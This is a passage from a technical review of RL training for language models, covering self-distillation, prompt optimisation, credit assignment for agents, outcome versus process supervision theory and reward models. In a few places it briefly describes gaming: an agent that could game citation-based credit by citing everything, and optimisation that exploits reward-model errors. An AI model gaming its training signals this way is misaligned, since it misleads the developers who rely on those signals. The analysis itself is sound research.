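Hübotter and colleagues then used SDPO to search for a solution to one problem at a time. They chose nine problems so hard that 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of including a success. A pass or fail mark is useless until the first success, but every failure comes with error messages, so SDPO could update the model after each batch of 16 attempts. Two alternatives, sampling independently and adding earlier feedback to the prompt, needed about three times as many attempts as SDPO to reach a 22% chance of having found a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found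 a solution 53% of the time, compared with 42% for independent sampling and 36% for adding feedback to the prompt. SDPO solved one problem on its 321st attempt that neither alternative solved. On 19 somewhat easier problems, SDPO reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 2.4.

The result covers only nine problems, and the threefold figure describes one point on the curve. But when the teacher was shown feedback once, it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts at almost all these problems. A model can apparently learn from many small corrections even when no single one is enough to solve the problem.

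### Whether the gains carry over to new problems

The LiveCodeBench experiment trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated it in October 2026 with half of the problems held back entirely. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 updates:

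| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO made the models much better at the problems they trained on and slightly to considerably worse at others. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead over GRPO on the training problems at 80 updates, where the original comparison stopped. But with the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on these problems after about 160 updates.

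Half of the 131 problems is only about 65, so GRPO's gain of 3.7 points amounts to two or three problems. Still, the pattern was the same in all three models, with four runs each. SDPO's original lead of 48.8% to 41.2% therefore isn't good evidence that it makes a model a better programmer in general. This objection doesn't apply to the search results, because the aim there was only to solve the given problem.

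SDPO training on chemistry also lowered Qwen3-8B's average on the other science subjects and tool use by 16.6 points, whereas GRPO training raised it by 1.6. Hübotter and colleagues had looked for this kind of forgetting after the programming runs and found little. The average on four general tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. How much a model forgets may depend on what it is trained on.

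### Training on revised answers, and training the teacher

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) takes a different approach. A large model acts as judge and criticises the first answer from the model in training, which then writes a second answer using the critique. Ordinary RL on both answers mostly failed to improve the first, which is the one that matters if the model won't receive critiques once it is in use.

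The first method trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. It treats the revision as a reply to the original question and makes it more or less probable according to its advantage, which is its mark minus the average mark of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would give them all zero, because it compares the revisions only with one another. The second method is ordinary RL in which the model also learns to predict what the judge will write.

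Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.8% before training on logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. It reached 37.3% with GRPO, 80.2% with the first method and 88.0% with the second. The gains in competition maths were much smaller. On one test, the score rose from 52.6% with GRPO to 54.8% with the first method and 56.7% with the second. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the first method did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the judge had 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model being trained. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, an advantage SDPO didn't have.

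In May 2026, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues criticised SDPO in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* because it doesn't train its teacher to interpret feedback. They argued that once the model has absorbed the easy corrections, adding the feedback to its prompt changes little, so the teacher has less and less to teach. In their SDPO runs, the teacher did get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as training went on.

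The criticism is only partly right. SDPO's teacher shares its parameters with the model in training and improves along with it, and Hübotter and colleagues found that the trained model ended up well above its teacher's initial accuracy. But the teacher's improvement is a by-product, whereas Li and colleagues train the teacher directly, updating it once for every five student updates. The teacher sees the feedback, and its updates use the true marks. They train it to give right answers a higher probability than the student does, and wrong answers a lower one.

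This took 30% to 55% more computing time and raised Qwen3-8B's average on science questions to 77.2%, compared with 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it scored 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. Li and colleagues used the original division of test cases, so the objection about reused problems applies to their programming result too. Their GRPO runs also came within 1.7 points of SDPO, compared with 7.6 points originally, which suggests that much of the original gap depended on how well each group had tuned GRPO.

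### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A developer who can't change a model's parameters can still change its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this for systems made of one or more language-model calls, each with its own prompt. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a pool that contains only the original system, and scores it on every task in a validation set.
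2. It picks a system from the pool to improve. Each validation task counts as a vote for whichever systems score highest on it, and a system with more votes is more likely to be picked.
3. It runs that system on a few training tasks and saves the reasoning, the tool outputs, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
4. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the prompts.
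5. The revised system attempts the same few tasks. If its score improves, it joins the pool and the search scores it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, the search returns the system with the best average validation score.

The voting keeps prompts that are unusually good at a few tasks and contain lessons that might otherwise be lost. On four tasks, it raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, about twice the gain from always improving the current best prompt.

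One prompt began as a single-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version added that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks using Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each.

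| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

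GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME. The headline claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Comparing total budgets, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer attempts. It used most of them for validation, and had learned from the text of only 79 to 737 attempts by the time it found its best prompts.

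GEPA differs from GRPO in two ways, since it reads text and it changes prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against treating such a comparison as a general verdict on RL, and cites a simpler prompt search that also did well, though GRPO still won on some tasks. Experiments by Song and colleagues help separate the two differences by including Feedback Descent, a method that uses critiques but doesn't change the weights. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles it scored 5.5%, no better than the untrained model, while GRPO reached 37.3%. On story writing it beat GRPO, by 8.25 to 6.83 out of 10. Better instructions seem to help most when the model already has the skill but doesn't know what the task requires.

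Later trials of GEPA have had mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested it on two newer models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. Accuracy on competition maths rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. Much of the DeepSeek gain came from getting the model to finish its answers in a form the marking program could read. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had gained 20 points with the older Qwen3-8B, neither model improved.

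Giummarra and colleagues attribute some of the disappointments to the optimiser's curse. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, GEPA chose among nine prompts using 100 validation tasks and reported a gain of 1.3 points. In their simulation, noise alone typically produced a gain of 2.6 points, and the chosen prompt scored 0.8 points lower than the original on new questions. The validation gain of 6.0 points on maths was larger than noise would usually produce, and the improvement persisted on new problems.

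In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA was used to search for a prompt that would make a model endorse users' actions about as often as people do. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had not improved on the original prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a worse result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. Much of it consisted of lessons about particular training tasks, and performance fell on new tasks.

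### When the critique is wrong

In SDPO's example, the model's first program was arguably correct, since most people would take "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n. The comment changed the requirement, and the update would teach the model to leave n out when it gets the same request again. SDPO would have taught the model this even if the comment had been a mistake. Unlike a computer's error message, which accurately reports what happened, a critique from a person or a model may be wrong.

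Text feedback can therefore act as a surrogate for the true score. SDPO moves the model towards whatever the teacher prefers after reading the feedback, rather than directly raising that score. Hübotter and colleagues accept that this makes their advantages biased, while GRPO's are unbiased but noisier. Mixing the two methods worked better than SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which was presumably poor at interpreting feedback, and slightly worse on an 8-billion-parameter model.

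Other methods use the true score to limit the harm from a bad critique. Song and colleagues weight each revised answer by its score, and GEPA discards a rewrite that doesn't raise the score, so a wrong critique mostly wastes attempts. This protection depends on the quality of the score. When Agrawal and colleagues deliberately reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt full of irrelevant trivia that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%.

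The clearest failures of self-distillation are in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that SDPO collapsed there and that training the teacher only delayed the collapse, so GRPO remained the best method. They hypothesise that imprecise critiques pushed the model towards faulty steps. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO took Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, to a score of zero within 20 updates. In science, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did about as well with its own critiques as with successful attempts for feedback, which shows that critiques needn't come from a better model.

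Training can go wrong even if the feedback is correct. A teacher that has seen the solution has little reason to write "wait" or consider alternatives, so the model learns to drop checks it still needs when it works alone. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that suppressing these expressions of doubt can substantially harm reasoning, even when all the training answers are right. *DemoPSD* (2026) adds that the teacher's probabilities partly depend on information the model will never have. The model can't learn that part as a general rule, but it can memorise the answer to each question. This would explain why SDPO's performance often peaks early and then declines. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, reports that the main failure is that the model's lines of reasoning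 gradually become less varied.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured the mismatch between teacher and outcome more directly. They compared the parameter changes that SDPO makes with those that would raise the true reward on unseen problems. With the Qwen3 models, SDPO's changes matched these less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from them.

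## Dividing one result among the many decisions of an agent

A software agent that repairs a bug reads files, searches the code, edits it and runs tests, but the developer learns only at the end whether the repair works. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, where a turn is one model response plus whatever the environment returns. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt fails, a bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible turns after it. The paper surveys 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that divide the credit more finely.

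Suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of success before turn 3. It then runs a command that overwrites a file it needs, and the chance falls to 0.1. With $V(s_t)$ for the chance of success in the situation before turn $t$, the turn's credit is its advantage,

$$c_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=0.1-0.4=-0.3.$$

Over a whole attempt, these credits add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start, because each turn's "after" is the next turn's "before". If the first two turns didn't change that chance and the attempt fails, the total is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, of which turn 3 receives −0.3 and the credits for the 61 later turns add up to −0.1. GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, would give −0.4 to every turn.

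The −0.3 may be partly due to luck. If the command did damage only because a server happened to be down, the same choice would usually have been harmless. The figure also depends on what one compares the command with. Suppose the agent runs this command a quarter of the time and otherwise does something with a 0.5 chance of success. Its average chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4. The command's 0.1 chance is 0.3 below that average and 0.4 below the alternative. Zhang warns that papers use the word "credit" for several such quantities, which may differ.

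Nobody observes the 0.4 or the 0.1, since each attempt produces only one result. Developers have to estimate them.

### Running the agent again from a saved state

The most direct way to estimate a command's contribution to the result is to save the environment before and after the command, let the agent finish many times from each saved state, and compare the success rates. Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same policy, time limit and marking rule.

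This method takes a lot of compute. With 32 reruns from each state, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 30 points. Doing this before each of 64 turns takes 2,048 reruns. Reruns from later states have fewer turns to complete, so dividing the credit for one attempt takes about as much compute as 1,040 full attempts, or some 136 million tokens. Most turns also matter far less than turn 3, and measuring a change of 2 points with a standard error of 1 point would take about 4,800 reruns from each state.

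Restoring a state exactly is also hard. Feeding the saved text back into the model doesn't restore the files, web pages or databases that the agent had changed, so Prefix Sampling reruns the saved commands. Even the model's internal state may differ slightly after it rereads the text. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much their results differ, since a credit smaller than that difference means little.

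### Predicting the result partway through

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an episode. Developers can train one on human ratings of each step, which are slow and expensive to collect, or on final results. To use final results, they run several attempts from each intermediate state and train the model to predict the share that succeed. The trained model can then score a new state in a single pass, so developers run these extra attempts once instead of at every update.

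Training can reward each step by the predicted chance of success or by the change in that chance, and the choice affects which policy the agent learns. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the advantage function of any policy, which measures the expected change, can serve as an optimal process reward, while rewarding the predicted chance itself can lead to a worse policy. In an invented example, two routes start with a 0.4 chance of success and take three steps. On the first route, the predicted chance after each step is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so it always succeeds. On the second it is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Adding up the predicted chances gives 2.0 for the first route and 2.6 for the second, so training would favour the second, because this sum counts the same prospect of success again at every step. Adding up the changes gives +0.6 and +0.4, so training would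 favour the first route, which is the better one.

A process reward model is a surrogate, and Zhang argues that until someone checks its scores against reruns, they are predictions that may not measure what a step caused. A similar problem can affect evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, found that researchers are adding step-by-step signals to both training and evaluation as tasks get longer. If the two sets of signals share a mistaken idea of progress, an agent could improve on both without completing more tasks. The experiments below avoid this risk by measuring final success or the correctness of the final answer.

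### Judging a step in hindsight

Another approach starts from successful attempts and looks for actions that are more common there than usual. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{P(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

The agent above runs the damaging command 25% of the time. Among successful attempts, the command appears only 0.25 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 6.25% of the time. Both sides of the equation equal 0.25, and a ratio below 1 means the action made success less likely. The left side is useful because it requires only the probabilities of actions, which a language model already assigns.

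*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called HCAPO on this idea. After a successful attempt, the trainer puts the final outcome in the model's prompt and scores each of the agent's actions by how probable it becomes. It divides each score by the average for that attempt, limits the ratio to a fixed range and multiplies it by the reward. It then standardises the product and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Like SDPO, HCAPO uses the same model, given extra information, to judge the actions.

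Dividing by the attempt's average is a shortcut. In Bayes' rule, the divisor is the same action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, which Tan and colleagues consider intractable for actions written in ordinary language. An action that was predictable anyway, such as opening a cupboard after walking up to it, may therefore score well without contributing much. Because the ratios are multiplied by the reward, they also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones in an attempt whose reward is zero.

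Tan and colleagues nonetheless found that HCAPO outperformed GRPO on two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks that an agent performs through text commands. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 77.6% with GRPO and 91.4% with HCAPO, rising to 96.9% when HCAPO also spread credit over neighbouring steps. On WebShop, the success rate was 66.1% with GRPO and 73.8% with HCAPO.

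*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) uses the right side of Bayes' rule instead. If an action always leads from a state $s$ to the same next state $s'$, the ratio becomes $V(s')/V(s)$, so the trainer needs only $V$, the chance of success from each state. The step's credit is the logarithm of that ratio, or $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$ for the damaging command. A step from 0.04 to 0.01 would get the same credit, although it lowers the chance of success by only 3 percentage points instead of 30.

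To estimate the chances of success, GraphHCA combines all the attempts at a task into one map of states. Suppose that four of eight attempts pass through the kitchen, where two go on to the cupboard and two to the bedroom. The other four bypass the kitchen, and two of them reach the cupboard and two the bedroom. Three of the four attempts that reach the cupboard succeed, as does one of the four that reach the bedroom. The estimates are 0.75 for the cupboard, 0.25 for the bedroom and 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the kitchen. Going from the kitchen to the cupboard therefore has a credit of $\log(0.75/0.5)=+0.41$, and going to the bedroom has a credit of $\log(0.25/0.5)=-0.69$. An attempt that went to the cupboard and failed later still gets positive credit for going there. GraphHCA also lowers the estimate for detours by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which this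 example leaves out.

The trainer then standardises the credits among all the moves that leave the same state, which discards their size. With two moves in each direction, each move towards the cupboard gets +1 and each move towards the bedroom gets −1. They would get the same scores if the estimates were 0.51 and 0.49, so a small chance difference can affect training as much as a decisive one.

GraphHCA raised success on ALFWorld by up to 24.6 points over GRPO and up to 4.7 points over the best competing method that assigns credit to individual steps. It also avoids HCAPO's extra pass through the model, which took about 10 seconds in the comparison by Zhu, Ren and colleagues. GraphHCA's derivation assumes that the environment responds predictably and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. The first assumption would fail on a live website whose pages change between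 visits.

### Giving some turns more weight

Reweighting methods change how much an existing credit counts at each turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which mixes two credits. One is the credit for the whole attempt, as in GRPO. The other comes from an earlier method, GiGPO, which compares turns that began from the same observation by how well their attempts went afterwards.

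GACA relies more on the second credit at turns where the agent's response was surprising. It measures surprise by how improbable the response's tokens were on average, then divides by the average for the attempt to get a score $c$. The weight on the step credit is

$$\lambda=\min(0.5+0.25c,\;1).$$

Suppose a turn has a credit of −1.0 for the whole attempt, which failed, and +0.6 for the step. If the response was as surprising as the attempt's average, then $c=1$ and $\lambda=0.75$, and the mixture is 0.25 × (−1.0) + 0.75 × 0.6 = +0.2. If the response was highly predictable, with $c=0.4$, then $\lambda=0.6$ and the mixture is −0.04. The step's credit gets more weight when the response is surprising because an agent's uncertainty often reflects a real choice between actions, and it is valuable to know which one worked. But a response can also be surprising because of unusual wording that makes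 no difference to the action.

GACA has the highest success rates in the comparison in its own paper, which takes the GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier work. The HCAPO figures come from Tan and colleagues, whose GRPO figures for the larger model match those in the GACA paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
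| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO, without smoothing | – | 91.4% | – | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

Much of the gap between GACA and GRPO probably comes from other differences in training. The GACA experiments also include a run that trained the smaller model on ALFWorld under the same conditions as the full method, but using only the credit for the whole attempt, which makes it nearly the same as GRPO. This run reached 85.9%, compared with 72.8% for the quoted GRPO run. Against this fairer baseline, GACA's advantage falls from 24 points to 11.

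Other tests under the same conditions help explain those 11 points. Step credit alone reached 84.6%, slightly less than whole-attempt credit alone. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, so combining them accounts for about 7 of the 11 points and adapting the mixture for about 4. When the experimenters shuffled the surprise scores among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%, which is strong evidence that the scores pick out useful turns. But they trained only one model for each setting and chose its best checkpoint on the same 128 tasks that produced the reported score. The 4 points from adapting the mixture amount to about five tasks. The final checkpoint scored 96.1%, so choosing the best one inflated the result only slightly, but a second training run might change it by more.

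*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify the important turns itself. When the agent's history on a long search task fills its context, the amount of text it can work with at once, the agent replaces the history with a summary that cites the turns that supplied the main evidence. In successful attempts, the trainer gives the cited turns extra weight.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the trainer compares its citations with those in other attempts at the same question. In one example, the agent must find when a woman named Catherine died, and she is identified only by a reference to the birthplace of a man named Franco Silva. If at least two successful attempts cite a search for the birthplace and no failed attempt does, that search gets a larger boost. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the boost disappears. If at least two failed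 attempts cite a search and no successful one does, the search gets a larger penalty. The trainer treats two searches as the same when they return mostly the same documents.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require repeated searches, Self-Credit beat the best rival training method by 8.5 points with an eight-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. These leads amount to about seven and five of the 83 test questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of web research tasks. Its gains of 36 to 37 points over the untrained models include the benefit of RL and of writing summaries, so they are weak evidence about credit assignment. Yin and colleagues found that the larger penalty for searches common to failed attempts mattered at every model size they tested.

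### When identical logs fit opposite explanations

All these methods except rerunning draw conclusions from attempts that have already happened. Zhang gives an example in which no amount of such data can determine whether an action helped or hurt. A hidden coin decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the log records the action but not the coin. The agent takes A on heads and B on tails, and the reward is always 1. The following two worlds would produce exactly the same log:

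| Coin | Action taken | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, first world | Reward for the other action, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first world, A always works and B works only on tails, so choosing A instead of B raises the average reward by ½. In the second, B always works and A works only on heads, so choosing A instead of B lowers it by ½. Every row of the log has a reward of 1 in both worlds, and a longer log would only add identical rows. An experimenter could tell the worlds apart by restoring the state from before the choice and trying the other action.

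The example is less of a concern for an ordinary language-model agent than it first appears, because the agent samples its next action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its prompt. If the log includes the entire prompt, a hidden fact about the environment can have influenced the choice only through what was logged, so comparing actions that followed identical prompts is fair. The problem arises when the log omits something that affected the choice, such as an image the agent saw.

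It can also arise when a trainer groups situations that look identical but are not. After 30 turns, two attempts almost never have the same prompt, so GiGPO, GACA and GraphHCA match them by the current observation or state. Suppose two agents reach the same product page, but only one has read the full specification. That agent is more likely both to click "buy" and to have found the right product. Comparing the two would give the click some of the credit that belongs to the reading. The GACA paper acknowledges that its groups can mix different histories, and the derivation behind GraphHCA assumes that history makes no difference. The gains on ALFWorld and WebShop suggest that these errors are tolerable in short tasks with simple states, but similar-looking situations in software projects can differ in far more ways.

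### Whether every step needs its own mark

A developer could pay people to mark each step instead of estimating credit from final results. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which marks only the final result. Several theoretical papers have calculated how many more episodes a learner needs when it sees only the results. The answers range from hardly any to exponentially many, depending on the assumptions.

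Jia and colleagues assume that an episode's result is the sum of hidden scores for its steps. The learner uses a fixed collection of past episodes to find the step scores that best fit the recorded totals, much as someone could work out the price of each item in a shop from enough receipts that list the items but give only the total. If bread and milk always appear together, nobody can work out their separate prices from the receipts, but this doesn't matter as long as future customers also buy them together.

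The learner therefore needs data that cover what the new policy will do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it. With $H$ steps per episode, $n$ episodes and $M$ candidate rules for assigning step marks, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with high probability, at most of the order of

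$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log M}{n}}.$$

The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy thus grows as a power of the length, not exponentially. Surprisingly, the data only need to cover individual steps. Suppose the data come from an agent that makes 64 two-way choices at random, and the new policy always makes the right choice. If the state records only which step the agent has reached, each right choice appears in half the episodes, so $C=2$. The complete sequence of right choices has a probability of one in $2^{64}$, or about one in $1.8\times10^{19}$. Earlier analyses required coverage of whole sequences, so they would have given no useful guarantee for this data.

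For a language model, however, the state is normally the entire text so far. Each state then has only one history, so covering the last step means covering the whole sequence, and $C$ can be as large as $2^{64}$ in the same example. Learning from step marks has the same difficulty because it also requires coverage. So although the theorem shows that outcome marking is not much worse than step marking, both may be impractical.

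*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) determines more exactly how many extra episodes a learner needs when it sees only totals. With step marks between 0 and 1, an allowed shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the total, and good coverage, such a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for one that sees every mark. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor of $H$, even where the environment is completely predictable and each step offers only two choices. A simpler calculation suggests why length matters. If the marks for 64 steps have independent noise of the same size, their total has 64 times the variance of one mark, so it takes about 64 times as many episodes to see the effect of changing one step. The dependence on length is the same when the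 learner sees comparisons between pairs of episodes instead of numerical totals.

The number of past episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the result isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. To get within 1/8 of the best possible success rate in their hardest cases, a learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ past episodes for a task with $H$ steps, or 262,144 for 20 steps. Almost every episode in the data fails, and the learner can't tell from a failure which steps were wrong.

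Whether a pass or fail on a software task resembles this case depends greatly on the starting policy. An agent that gets each of 64 necessary steps right 98.6% of the time succeeds in about 41% of its attempts, so its results are informative. At 50% per step, it would almost never succeed. Real agents can also notice and undo mistakes, so not every step has to be right the first time. The exponential growth in the number of attempts needed is a more serious obstacle for a weak starting policy.

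*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose what to try next instead of learning from a fixed collection of data. When a coverage measure for the environment is small, seeing only total rewards again multiplies the number of episodes needed by about the episode length. But the paper also constructs two-step problems, with rewards determined by $d$ features, where the gap is much larger. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only totals needs a number exponential in $d$.

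Adding two marks together can hide information that they give separately, as a simplified example shows. Let $x$ measure how closely an action matches an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space, and let the marks be $x-0.5$ and $\max(0,\,0.5-x)$. The first mark changes whenever $x$ does, so the learner can find the direction quickly. The total is $\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, which is zero unless $x$ exceeds 0.5. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one-in-a-million chance of that. This doesn't contradict the favourable result, because covering so many possible directions makes the coverage measure very large.

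Chen, Jia and colleagues also found that a learner that explores using only totals can fail if it fits a model of the step marks before deciding where to explore. An error in the model can keep the learner from trying the episodes that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the marks and the values together.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, examined a compromise in which a person marks a few segments of each episode. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If each mark is a numerical total with noise, dividing an episode into more segments hardly helps. If each mark is a pass or fail whose probability depends on the segment's total, it can help enormously. The learner's total loss during training contains the factor

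$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of equal segments and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward for one step. For 64 steps with $r_{\max}=0.1$, the factor is 24.5 for one segment and 2.2 for four. Another factor of $\sqrt{m}$ doubles the loss with four segments, so the net improvement is about fivefold. Shorter segments help because they keep the pass rate further from 0 and 1, where a mark carries little information. Choosing the boundaries according to what happened in the episode gave no better guarantee than equal segments.

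The differences come down to how the marks combine and what the data cover:

| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost of seeing only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed data with good coverage; the result is a sum | At most a power of the length |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed data with good coverage; the result is a sum | One factor of length |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed data; every step must succeed | Can be exponential in the length |
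| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Agent explores; good coverage; the result is a sum | About one factor of length |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Agent explores; two steps; no limit on coverage | Can be exponential in the number of features |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent explores; linear rewards; numerical totals | Very little |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent explores; linear rewards; pass or fail | Exponential in the length of a segment |

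Process supervision can also provide information that final results don't contain. Jia and colleagues cite early work on it by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023), and note that step marks can catch a solution that goes wrong in the middle but still reaches the right answer. A program that checks only the final answer gives such a solution full marks, so a model trained on any number of those marks wouldn't learn that the reasoning was faulty. Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this benefit, because it assumes that the result is the sum of the marks a person would give to the steps. If a developer wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers, the step marks measure part of the outcome the developer wants.

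Jia and colleagues suggest that when only the final result matters, any observed advantage of process supervision probably reflects weak algorithms, not a lack of information in the results. The agent experiments give this some support. GACA learned only from final results and a small penalty for invalid actions, yet it beat training on whole-attempt credit by 11 points under the same conditions. The results therefore contained useful information that the simpler method had missed. But the experiment didn't include human marks for individual steps, so it can't show whether those would have helped further.

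When results are slow, even one extra factor of task length in the number of attempts can take too much machine time. If ten attempts with step marks were enough for a 64-step task, an extra factor of 64 would mean 640 attempts with final results alone. At 100 machine-hours per attempt, the total would be 64,000 machine-hours instead of 1,000. Marking the steps could cost much less than the extra machine time.

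## Reward models that stand in for human judgement

People can mark an agent's steps, and for many tasks they also have to judge the final result, because no program can mark a summary or a piece of advice as it would a sum. But R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million marks, far more than most developers could buy from human readers, and training would have to wait while people marked each batch. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and optimise the language model against those predictions. The reward model scores an answer almost immediately, but it makes mistakes, and optimisation favours the answers it scores too highly.

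### Fitting and optimising a reward model

A person reads a question $x$ and two answers, $a$ and $b$, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,a)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that the person picks $a$:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

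Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. The trainer adjusts the parameters to lower the average of $-\log P$ over the choices people made. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss for that comparison is 0.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.27. If the rejected answer leads by one point, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has size 0.73, so the model learns most from the choices it predicted wrongly.

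Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a score means nothing on its own. Each comparison also provides at most one bit of information, and often much less because people disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

Developers then use the scores for RL or for best-of-N. In RL, they usually subtract a KL penalty and maximise

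$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

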